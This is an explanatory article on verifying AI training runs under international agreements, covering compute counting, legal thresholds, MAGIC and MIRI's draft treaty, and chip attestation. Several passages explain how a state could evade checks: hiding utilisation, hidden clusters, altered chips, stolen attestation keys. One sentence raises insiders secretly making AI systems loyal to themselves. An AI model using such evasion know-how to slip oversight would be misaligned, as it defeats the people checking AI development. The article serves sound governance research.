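# Verifying AI training runs as an alternative to centralising AI development

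## What is a training run, and what could an outsider check about it?

Verification of AI training means that an outside party checks what a company or state has done with its AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers build large models. Researchers have proposed it as a way to enforce international agreements on AI, including limits on how much computing anyone may use to train a model. It is an alternative to centralised development, a more drastic proposal in which one national or international body would own or operate all work on the most advanced models. Under verification, laboratories would stay under separate control, so enforcement would rely on the checks. How well the checks could work depends on what a training run physically involves and which of its traces an outsider can examine.

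### From text to a working model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, consist of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the computation that sets them. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the developer's software feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the software calculates how much each parameter contributed to the prediction error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens.

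Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and the parameters are adjusted to favour the attempts that scored well. These later stages used to need little computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that most training computation still went into pre-training, but that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used about 20% of the computing budget for its R1 reasoning model on later stages. They wrote that they would probably not have foreseen this a year earlier.

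Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. It needs only forward passes and changes no parameters. The same chips can do both training and inference, so an outsider who knows only that a data centre exists and how big it is cannot tell whether it trains models or serves customers. Reinforcement learning blurs the line further, because it uses inference during training to generate the model's attempts at tasks.

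A frontier run needs many chips because it involves so much arithmetic and because the model is too large for one chip's memory. The run in the worked example below would take a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, nearly 2,500 years. A model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 810 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Developers therefore split both the model and the data across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. Meta used 16,384 H100s for its Llama 3.1 405B model, and xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 in July 2024. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a run at two to four months. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to about 7 megawatts, excluding cooling, the network and the rest of the servers.

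This bulk attracts would-be verifiers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, argues for checking computation because it is necessary for frontier models, physically detectable, possible to withhold, easy to quantify and concentrated in few hands (one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips). Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and leave little trace. Inspecting the finished model does not help much either, since the Board judges current techniques for interpreting models inadequate for proving anything to another party.

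### Counting the computation

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it. There are two ways to arrive at that total. The count from the model is:

> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from adding the operations in the two passes. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count. The formula leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require, but the error is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

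The count from the hardware is:

> FLOP = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum listed on the chip's data sheet, close to 10^15 FLOP per second for an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. In practice it is between 20% and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

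Running 10,000 such chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation gives 10,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the other formula, that is enough to train a model of 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens.

An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates would have to guess the utilisation. The 20% to 60% range puts this run anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer had used 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the peak speed, the top of the range would rise to about 9 × 10^25. Coarse facts about hardware therefore give little more than the order of magnitude. The two counts are close for models whose developers disclosed the necessary details, and even with some guesswork they typically differ by no more than a factor of two.

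Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require both figures, since a developer who understated the training tokens would then have to misstate the chip-hours to match. Parameters and tokens reveal a model's architecture and the size of its data, which companies guard closely, whereas chip numbers, hours and average utilisation reveal less. Partly for that reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware count for regulation.

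Somebody still has to decide which work counts toward a model's total. Erben and colleagues would count only the work that shaped the final model, leaving out failed experiments and abandoned branches. That is sensible for judging a model, but it means a cluster always does more work than the sum of its models' official totals.

### The thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of enforcement methods, notes that a rule can set the threshold in total FLOP, which limits a training run, or in FLOP per second, which limits a cluster. Current law sets its thresholds for models in total FLOP.

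The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may pose systemic risk. The example run uses three times that amount, and its 10,000 chips would cross the threshold after 29 days. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that providers may use either method of counting but must keep records of how they did it. The trade publication PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office was scheduled to gain full enforcement powers in August 2026. Erben and colleagues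 advised raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that the current one catches too many older models, but the Act still uses 10^25.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The example run reaches a third of the threshold, and its cluster would need more than nine months to reach all of it. Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other laboratories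 to exceed it soon. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The United States has no such federal rule in force. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025, according to Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would restore the 10^26 threshold. In late November its sponsors were still rewriting the clause on how far it overrides state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

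All of these thresholds work as tripwires. A developer above the line owes documents, tests and incident reports, and may carry on training. An agreement to limit AI development would need a ceiling, and the proposals for one can sit far lower: Rahman describes a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that would ban pre-training above 10^24 FLOP, which the example cluster would pass in under three days. A ceiling also gives a developer or a state a much stronger motive to lie than a reporting duty does. The existing laws lean heavily on what companies report about themselves. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53 a year after its passage, call for California to strengthen the means by which outsiders evaluate and assess those claims. (Any fixed number also loses meaning over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP.)

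### Four questions for a verifier

The fullest account of what an outsider would have to establish is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American research institute. It borrows two terms from computer security. The *prover*, a company or government, operates the chips and makes a claim about them. The *verifier*, a government body or third party, checks the claim. The prover hands over a *declaration* of which large clusters it owns and what it has used them for, backed by the model's parameters, the training data and the code. The paper assumes technology that lets the verifier test this material without being able to copy it. It covers only large-scale work, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

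Checking compliance then breaks down into four questions:

1. *Does the declaration describe the work truthfully?* A prover might claim that a cluster spent the spring answering customers' queries when it was training a model.
2. *Does the work, truthfully described, obey the rules?* An honest declaration can still show training data that an agreement prohibits, or a release that lacked a required approval.
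3. *Did the declared chips do anything else?* A prover might fit an extra run in around the declared ones.
4. *Do undeclared clusters exist?* They could stand alone, hide inside a known data centre, or consist of many small sites under one controller.

If the declared work is compliant and there is no undeclared work, then all the work is compliant, so the four answers together are enough. Small violations under several headings could add up to a large one, so Baker and colleagues would set the limit for each heading lower than the overall limit. A prover who means to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a careful cheat depends on the weakest check, not the average. For example, a regime with a 95% chance of catching false declarations and a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster has roughly a 30% chance of catching a careful cheat.

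Finding undeclared work is harder than testing declared work. A declared run comes with material to test, and one failed test exposes a lie, but to show that nothing else happened, the verifier must account for every chip and every hour. Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example truthfully declares the 90-day run at 40% utilisation. If the chips in fact ran at 60%, the undeclared 20% amounts to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for a second model above the European line, and the declared run would still pass every test. Sixty per cent is the top of the usual range, so this is close to a worst case. *Compute accounting*, which compares the work that known chips could have done with the work declared, therefore needs a tight estimate of what the hardware was capable of, and the operator has a strong incentive to understate it.

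Hidden clusters are harder to deal with than undeclared work on known chips, because there is no machine to inspect and no log to request. The verifier has to search a country, or count chips from the factory onwards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways of detecting unauthorised runs and data centres, along with techniques for evading them, and concludes that no single method is foolproof. Technical work tends to address only one of the two problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes that the verifier record a digital fingerprint of all traffic into and out of a data centre. The prover would later have to show that its declared work matches the fingerprint. This addresses undeclared work on known chips, but the paper puts undeclared clusters outside its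 scope.

Not every rule requires all four answers. A developer who only wants to show that a particular model came from particular data is making a positive claim, and Baker and colleagues note that a verifier can then skip or simplify some of the checks. An agreement that caps training runs requires the two hardest answers, because it involves verifying a negative claim, that nobody has trained a model above the limit.

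### How ready the methods are

The methods proposed for answering these questions are at three stages of development. A method is *in use* if regulators, companies or inspectors already rely on it for the purpose in question, *shown on real hardware* if someone has made it work in a trial or pilot, and *designed only* if it exists only as a proposal, a calculation or a simulation.

How far a check can be trusted depends on its purpose as much as on the technology. EU and Californian laws use FLOP totals that providers report themselves, but those providers have a legal address and something to lose. Rival states have never relied on such reports to check each other. Current AI chips include Confidential Computing, a security feature that lets two parties run an agreed test without seeing each other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety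 evaluations, so it counts as demonstrated on real hardware for checking a model's properties when the parties cooperate. However, Baker and colleagues expect that a capable state could break today's versions.

They outline six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside chips to interviews with staff, and warn that many of the technologies have "yet to be built or stress-tested". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, gives a rating of "requires R&D" to using compute accounting to prove that something did not happen. Experts gave the UN Scientific Advisory Board widely different estimates for developing verification hardware that rival states could trust, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgement that it was impossible.

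## Why might verification make a single AI project unnecessary?

Rival states might never trust each other's checks, so it is reasonable to ask whether they should run separate AI projects at all. Several researchers have proposed putting all of the most advanced work in a single project. To make a single project unnecessary, verification would have to achieve through checks what these plans would achieve through ownership.

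### The case for a single project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single AI project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most kinds of work. Member states would build one highly secure facility, MAGIC, and ban everyone else from training models above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies could still develop narrow systems, such as tools for reading medical scans.

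The main attraction of a single project is that it has no competitors to race. Safety work takes time and can make a model less capable, so a company that does a lot of it risks losing to one that does little. MAGIC could accept the delay. It would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and build stronger ones only after proving the current ones safe. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policies that includes the same consortium, relies on a global cap on computing to give the project time.

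Centralising AI development also makes dangerous work easier to monitor. Hausenloy and colleagues think that audits of finished models come too late, because a model may gain dangerous abilities during training. Overseers at a single facility could monitor every large training run and stop any of them. They would also have fewer copies of the model weights (a model's parameters) to protect from theft, and could keep them on a network with no connection to the internet.

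A single project also simplifies the law. Any large training run outside it is a violation, so nobody has to judge whether a foreign laboratory's safety tests were good enough or its intentions were peaceful.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They also concede that one institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead. Their plan, MAGIC, would still require verification. Its ban covers everyone outside the project, and each member state would have to verify that the others were enforcing it, at first through the cloud companies that rent out computing power and later by tracking chips. MAGIC would therefore still need a way to determine whether undeclared clusters exist.

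### Who would control it?

Whoever runs the only advanced AI project holds whatever power advanced AI confers, which could be a great deal. *AGI and World Government*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. This could happen if AI systems began improving AI so quickly that nobody else could catch up.

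In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson weigh this danger against the benefits of merging all Western work on AGI. The effect on racing is unclear. A merger would end competition between Western companies, but regulation could also slow them down. Competition also has some good effects, since companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Pooling all Western chips might widen the American lead over China, which would give the United States more time to pause later. However, China might respond by pooling its own chips or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply. The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with, but it would be a more valuable target and so attract more determined thieves.

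Merging AI projects would clearly concentrate power, though it is unclear by how much. No rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the public would lose the competition that pushes companies to sell good products cheaply. The merged project would also work more closely with the US government than any one of several companies would, and Hadshar and Davidson fear that this would make a coup easier. Insiders might, for instance, secretly make the AI systems loyal to themselves, and few outsiders could detect it. The project's founders could write safeguards into its charter, but a monopolist can drop such rules more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

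Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that centralisation would do more harm than good. This depends partly on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is below 10%. A reader who thinks the chance is far higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it slowed development.

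In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively favours a single project. His model is Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly built a satellite communications network. The United States and eight allies would found the project, other countries and large companies could join as non-founding members, and all members would ban frontier training outside it. MacAskill's main reason is that even a short monopoly would let the developers slow down at the critical stage, when a pause of a few months could matter a great deal. He accepts that the project would reach AGI sooner, since he wants it to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

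The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide routine matters alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the data centres would be on American soil, but the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for them. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could unlock the model without two-thirds of the founders.

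The plan includes these devices because MacAskill worries that the United States might seize the project once it had AGI. Shared ownership therefore still requires checks between states, but some of them now operate inside the project, where the member with the most votes and the most data centres also has the most to gain from defecting. MacAskill lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among his main hesitations, and is unsure that his plan is better than well-regulated private development.

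### The atomic precedent

The idea that inspection cannot restrain rivals goes back to the first months of the nuclear age. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State set up a committee under Dean Acheson to develop a policy on the international control of atomic energy. Most of the work was done by a board of consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, now better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied on inspection alone.

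Their reasons were partly technical. Peaceful atomic programmes and bomb programmes share many steps, so an inspector in a nationally owned plant has to find out what the owner plans to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates the uranium that bombs need, would require 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including where scientists worked. Few good scientists would want the job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would fall behind the science and fail to recognise a new way to make a bomb.

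*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives more weight to politics. As long as nations owned the plants, each would suspect the others, and the report describes that suspicion as a strong incentive to start a secret programme. Inspectors who publicly questioned a nation's good faith would add to the friction.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the uranium ore and run the dangerous plants itself. An inspector who found someone else's mine would then not need to ask what it was for, since the mine alone would be a "red light".

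The agency would also do its own research so that its staff knew what to look for. Governments and private developers would continue to do less dangerous work.

The plan failed at the United Nations. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a revised version in June 1946, added punishments that no great power could veto. The United States meant to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and would not give up its veto. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

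The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies on the method the consultants had rejected. States without nuclear weapons may own reactors and enrichment plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them. The agency monitors over 700 declared facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft AI treaty that borrows heavily from nuclear agreements. Inspections have worked better than the consultants would have predicted, but they have not stopped every weapons programme. Iraq ran a secret one in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

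The treaty is an imperfect guide to AI, because it never required the main rivals to give up their weapons. The arms-control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer comparison. Under START I, signed in 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. But the inspectors were counting missiles, which have one purpose, whereas the same AI chips can serve customers one day and train a banned model the next. That difficulty also weakens the "red light". Under MAGIC, companies would keep chips for permitted work, so finding a data centre outside the project would not prove a violation, and inspectors would have to detect the illegal training run itself.

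### The argument for checking instead

According to the argument for verification, the rivalry that the 1946 consultants described comes partly from a lack of information. A state that would rather go slowly will still hurry if it cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back. Credible evidence that they are within an agreed limit removes that reason to hurry. Each state can then protect itself by checking on the others, without owning or running their laboratories.

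Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, applies the same reasoning to companies, arguing that safety rules can hold across an industry only if nobody can break them in secret to gain an advantage. He adds that modern cryptography could let states show compliance without revealing their secrets, which the inspectors of 1946 could not offer. Like Baker and colleagues, he doubts that today's tools would withstand a great power, but he thinks they are probably good enough for commercial models.

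A small example with invented numbers shows what information can and cannot do. Two states each decide whether to hold back or race. Each values the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome for a state | Value |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 |
| It races while the other holds back | 8 |
| Both race | 3 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 |

Suppose a state values the outcome at 10 if both it and its rival hold back, 8 if only it races, 3 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. If it believes its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 8p + 3(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is above 0.6. Two states that each put the chance at 50% will race, although both would prefer that neither did. Inspections that raised their confidence to 80% would lead both to hold back. Early warning also helps, because a state that learns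 of cheating in time can restart its own work. If that raises the worst outcome from 0 to 2, holding back is better whenever p is above one-third.

Now suppose racing alone is worth 12. A state would then cheat even if it were certain its rival was honest, so better information about the rival would make no difference. Only the fear of detection could restrain it. If a cheat who is caught ends up with 2, the chance of detection must exceed 20% to deter cheating. If racing alone is worth 30, perhaps because the winner could dominate everyone else, the chance must exceed 71%. A regime with a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster would therefore deter cheating when racing alone is worth 12, but not when it is worth 30.

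The argument that verification could make a single AI project unnecessary therefore assumes that the parties all want restraint, that outsiders can check whether they keep to a limit, that cheating is detected in time to respond, and that the response leaves cheaters with nothing to gain.

The shared wish for a halt is the most doubtful condition. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks, to agree to one. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to its draft, suggests building up to a halt in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then give notice of major training runs, test verification methods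 together and finally agree on binding limits.

The limit also has to reflect how dangerous a model could be. Scher and colleagues would rather cap models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they cap computation instead. Violations have to be detected within the breakout time, which is the time a cheat needs to finish a prohibited run.

The draft gives an accused state five days to answer an inquiry. It allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe. If the United States or China cheated, the more credible response may be for the other to start racing again, which works only if it is not already too far behind.

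### Four ways to organise the work

Proposals differ in who owns the laboratories, who controls the chips and what anybody checks. They fall into four broad types.

| Arrangement | Who owns the leading laboratories | Who controls the chips | What others check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single international project, such as MAGIC | The member states together | The project, for large training runs; companies, for permitted work | That nobody else trains above the cap |
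| Single national project | One government, or a company working closely with it | That government | Whatever domestic overseers can see; foreign rivals rely on intelligence |
| Licensed private laboratories | Companies | Companies, under a regulator's conditions | That each laboratory meets the conditions of its licence |
| Treaty of verified caps, such as MIRI's draft | Companies and states, as now | Their owners, at monitored sites | Where the chips are, what they run and whether any run exceeds the cap |

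A single national project does not by itself reassure a foreign rival, and might alarm it. Licensing can restrain companies within one country. Hadshar and Davidson suggest, for example, that a central body should approve any training run that would produce a significantly more capable AI. But a US licensing rule does not bind a laboratory in China. Only an international project or a treaty lets rival states restrain each other, and both depend on finding hidden chips. An international project has one advantage over a treaty, because its members share the only large runs and need not check each other's declarations about them, but they have to trust whoever controls the project.

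### Does MIRI's treaty centralise AI by other means?

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the largest current runs. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025. The draft also bans further training above 10^23 FLOP on existing models, because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody can recall the copies. It allows runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but the developer must first report the code, the data and the expected computation. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site, and may allow only techniques on an official list.

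The treaty's hardware rules apply to clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to register these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and gather them into declared sites that inspectors can reach. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold to fit the treaty's training limits. A group could keep 16 H100s without registering them, but at 50% of peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

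Scher and colleagues call this step "centralization", but they mean the location and supervision of chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed agreements, and its table lists this kind of consolidation for only one, the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues would drop the requirement if chips could reliably report their own use, but they estimate that such chips would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they see destroying existing chips as the only feasible alternative to consolidation.

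Ownership is only part of control, however, and the agreement would centralise a great deal of authority. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A Dutch university that wanted to train a model at 10^23 FLOP would need permission from both Washington and Beijing if its government had signed. A technical body under the council would track the chips, could pause training runs it considered worrying, and would decide which AI research is too dangerous to allow. If inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

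MIRI's technical body would have authority to forbid, though, whereas the danger that Hadshar and Davidson describe comes mainly from a body that can build AI. The technical body would have no frontier model of its own, so taking it over would not give anyone a superintelligence. But it would hold the registers and know where almost all the chips were, which would make it easier for a government to seize those on its own territory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

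The draft also addresses two of the problems of 1946. The consultants feared that people who only inspected would fall behind the science, so the draft's technical body would test new models in the permitted range and adjust the limits as methods improved. Baruch had tried to take away the great powers' veto, and the Soviet Union refused. MIRI's draft lets the United States and China keep theirs, which makes it easier for them to sign but probably means the Council could never rule against either of them. Each would run its own intelligence effort alongside the shared inspections and could act on what it found.

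A cap cannot replace the research that MAGIC was meant to do. The treaty would give researchers time to work on AI safety, but someone would eventually have to decide how to build more powerful systems. Scher and colleagues list the conditions under which states might lift the ban, and one is the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution.

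## Can a chip prove what it is running?

MIRI's draft treaty would let owners keep small clusters where they are once chips could reliably report their own use. Current AI chips can do part of this. An Nvidia H100 can produce a signed statement about its identity and software, which someone in another country can check without trusting the chip's owner. This procedure, called remote attestation, already helps protect cloud customers' data, and many proposals for verifying AI agreements build on it.

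### From the factory key to the signed report

Attestation relies on two tools from cryptography. A *hash* is a short number computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different number. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since.

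The procedure has four steps:

1. *The maker puts a secret key into the chip.* Nvidia fuses a unique key into each H100 at the factory and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.
2. *The machine measures its software as it starts.* The chip loads only firmware, its built-in control software, that carries Nvidia's signature. This is secure boot. In measured boot, the machine also hashes each component it loads and stores the results, which engineers call measurements. In deployments of this kind, Cohere, an AI company, measures the firmware, the core of the operating system, the settings, the workload and the state of the AI chip.
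3. *The chip signs a report.* The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements. Because the number is new, the owner cannot send an old report from a day when the machine was running approved software.
4. *The verifier checks the report.* The chip's key signs the report, a certificate from the maker confirms the chip's key, and the maker's root certificate confirms that certificate. The verifier follows the chain up to the root, which the maker publishes.

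In the last step, the verifier also checks whether the maker has revoked a certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the possible results as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. The verifier also compares the measurements with values for approved software. Nvidia runs an online service that does this for its chips using stored "golden measurements", according to Intel's guide. Only an exact match passes, so even a harmless software update fails until someone adds its hash to the approved list.

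A large cluster also depends on its network. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends attestation to several of the company's network cards and to its NVLink6 switch, which connects AI chips to each other. A verifier could check this equipment as well as the chips.

### Trusted execution environments

A measurement describes the software at one moment, so it would be of little use if the owner could change the program afterwards. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating part of a processor, so that the operating system, the administrators and even the hardware's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside. Intel's version isolates a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. Nvidia's version, Confidential Computing, extends the protection to the H100 and later AI chips.

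Suppose a company wants to run its model in a customer's data centre without letting the customer copy it. The company sends the model's weights encrypted, and a key-release authority that both sides accept gives the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation report matches an agreed policy. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* describes this arrangement and lists the threats it protects against, including administrators reading the machine's memory and thieves taking unencrypted weights from its storage.

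On the three-step readiness scale, attestation is in use for this purpose. Under a treaty, though, the machines' owner might be a government that wants to deceive the verifier and would have them in its own buildings for years. Nvidia says its system does not protect against physical attacks or side channels, meaning information that leaks through a chip's physical behaviour.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 feasibility survey by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, sorts mechanisms into four grades: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D and speculative. Ansari rates attestation that builds on today's commercial features as near-term, and attestation that could resist a hostile state as requiring R&D.

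Size is another obstacle. Ansari, citing an earlier engineering report, writes that Nvidia's protection did not yet cover a job spread over several AI chips, although the company had suggested that its next generation would. For now, he considers these environments better suited to small tests on a single chip than to a full frontier training run.

### What a valid report establishes

*Independent Attestation Verification*, a guide from Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells attestation services, says a valid report establishes that the hardware is genuine, that it had particular firmware and software when it signed the report, and that the report is fresh. Lucid acknowledges that a report does not establish that the software is still running, that the software does what its makers claim, or that the hardware has no weaknesses. It advises customers to repeat the check periodically.

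Someone enforcing a limit on training needs to know more than that. Suppose every chip in the earlier example's cluster of 10,000 H100s returns a valid report. The measurements identify a common operating system, Nvidia's driver and a standard machine-learning framework, the toolkit developers use to write their models. A company needs all three whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model. The model, the data and the instructions may well be loaded after launch as ordinary files, which the measurements do not cover. The reports would then be identical in both cases, so they could not show that the computation was permitted.

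One remedy is to measure a program that supervises everything else. Two governments could inspect the program's source code, agree on its hash and require every chip to run it. The program would log each job, and a report with the agreed hash would show that the log came from software both sides had read. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this in which chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis, but part of it remains an open research problem. Even if the supervising software is trustworthy, someone still has to work out what a job does when its author has tried to disguise it.

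Reports from some chips also say nothing about the others. If 9,000 of the 10,000 chips return valid reports, the remaining 1,000 could be idle, broken or training a model. At 40% utilisation for 90 days they could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The verifier therefore needs a register of chips to know which reports are missing. (A chip could also attest to its location, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes as a way to support export controls.)

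Every chain of certificates ends with the chip's maker, which for most AI chips in data centres outside China is an American company. Nvidia could certify a chip with a hidden function, or the US government could order it to, and China could not tell from the chip's report. American inspectors would have the same worry about chips from Huawei. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of relying on chips. They want researchers to develop ways of scanning a finished chip to check that its layout matches a published design.

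### Physical access and evidence of tampering

In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat current trusted execution environments. A chip's report can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting that key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who obtained it could forge the reports.

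Nobody knows how to build a chip that a determined state could never open. Ansari argues for the easier goal of ensuring that tampering leaves evidence. He compares this with IAEA inspections, which cannot prevent a government from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it. A company that wants to avoid reporting rules is mostly limited to software tricks, which existing measures such as signed firmware can in principle counter. A state's laboratories could alter individual chips, but Ansari considers altering thousands of them economically implausible.

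Suppose inspectors can recognise an altered chip when they examine one. A single H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a cheat would have to alter about 320 chips to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 in that time. If those were among the 10,000 chips in the cluster, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If they examined only 30, they would have a 62% chance.

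Inspecting a sample of chips does not help if somebody introduced a weakness during design or manufacture, because every chip will have it and none will stand out. Ansari regards this as the more serious danger from states. Independent checks, such as sensors on the network or power supply, offer some protection because they do not rely on the chip's own report. A cheat would have to deceive them separately and make their readings match the chip's false report.

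### Metering

Attestation describes software. Several proposed mechanisms would instead record or restrict the computation itself, and metering, which counts a chip's FLOP, is the simplest.

The H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use, power and link traffic. New firmware could in principle include the totals in a signed report, and extra logic could keep them below a licensed maximum. This is the cheapest approach because it works with existing chips. Ansari also considers it the weakest, because engineers designed the counters for debugging and an owner can access them through the firmware. He suggests it for domestic regulation, where operators mostly cooperate.

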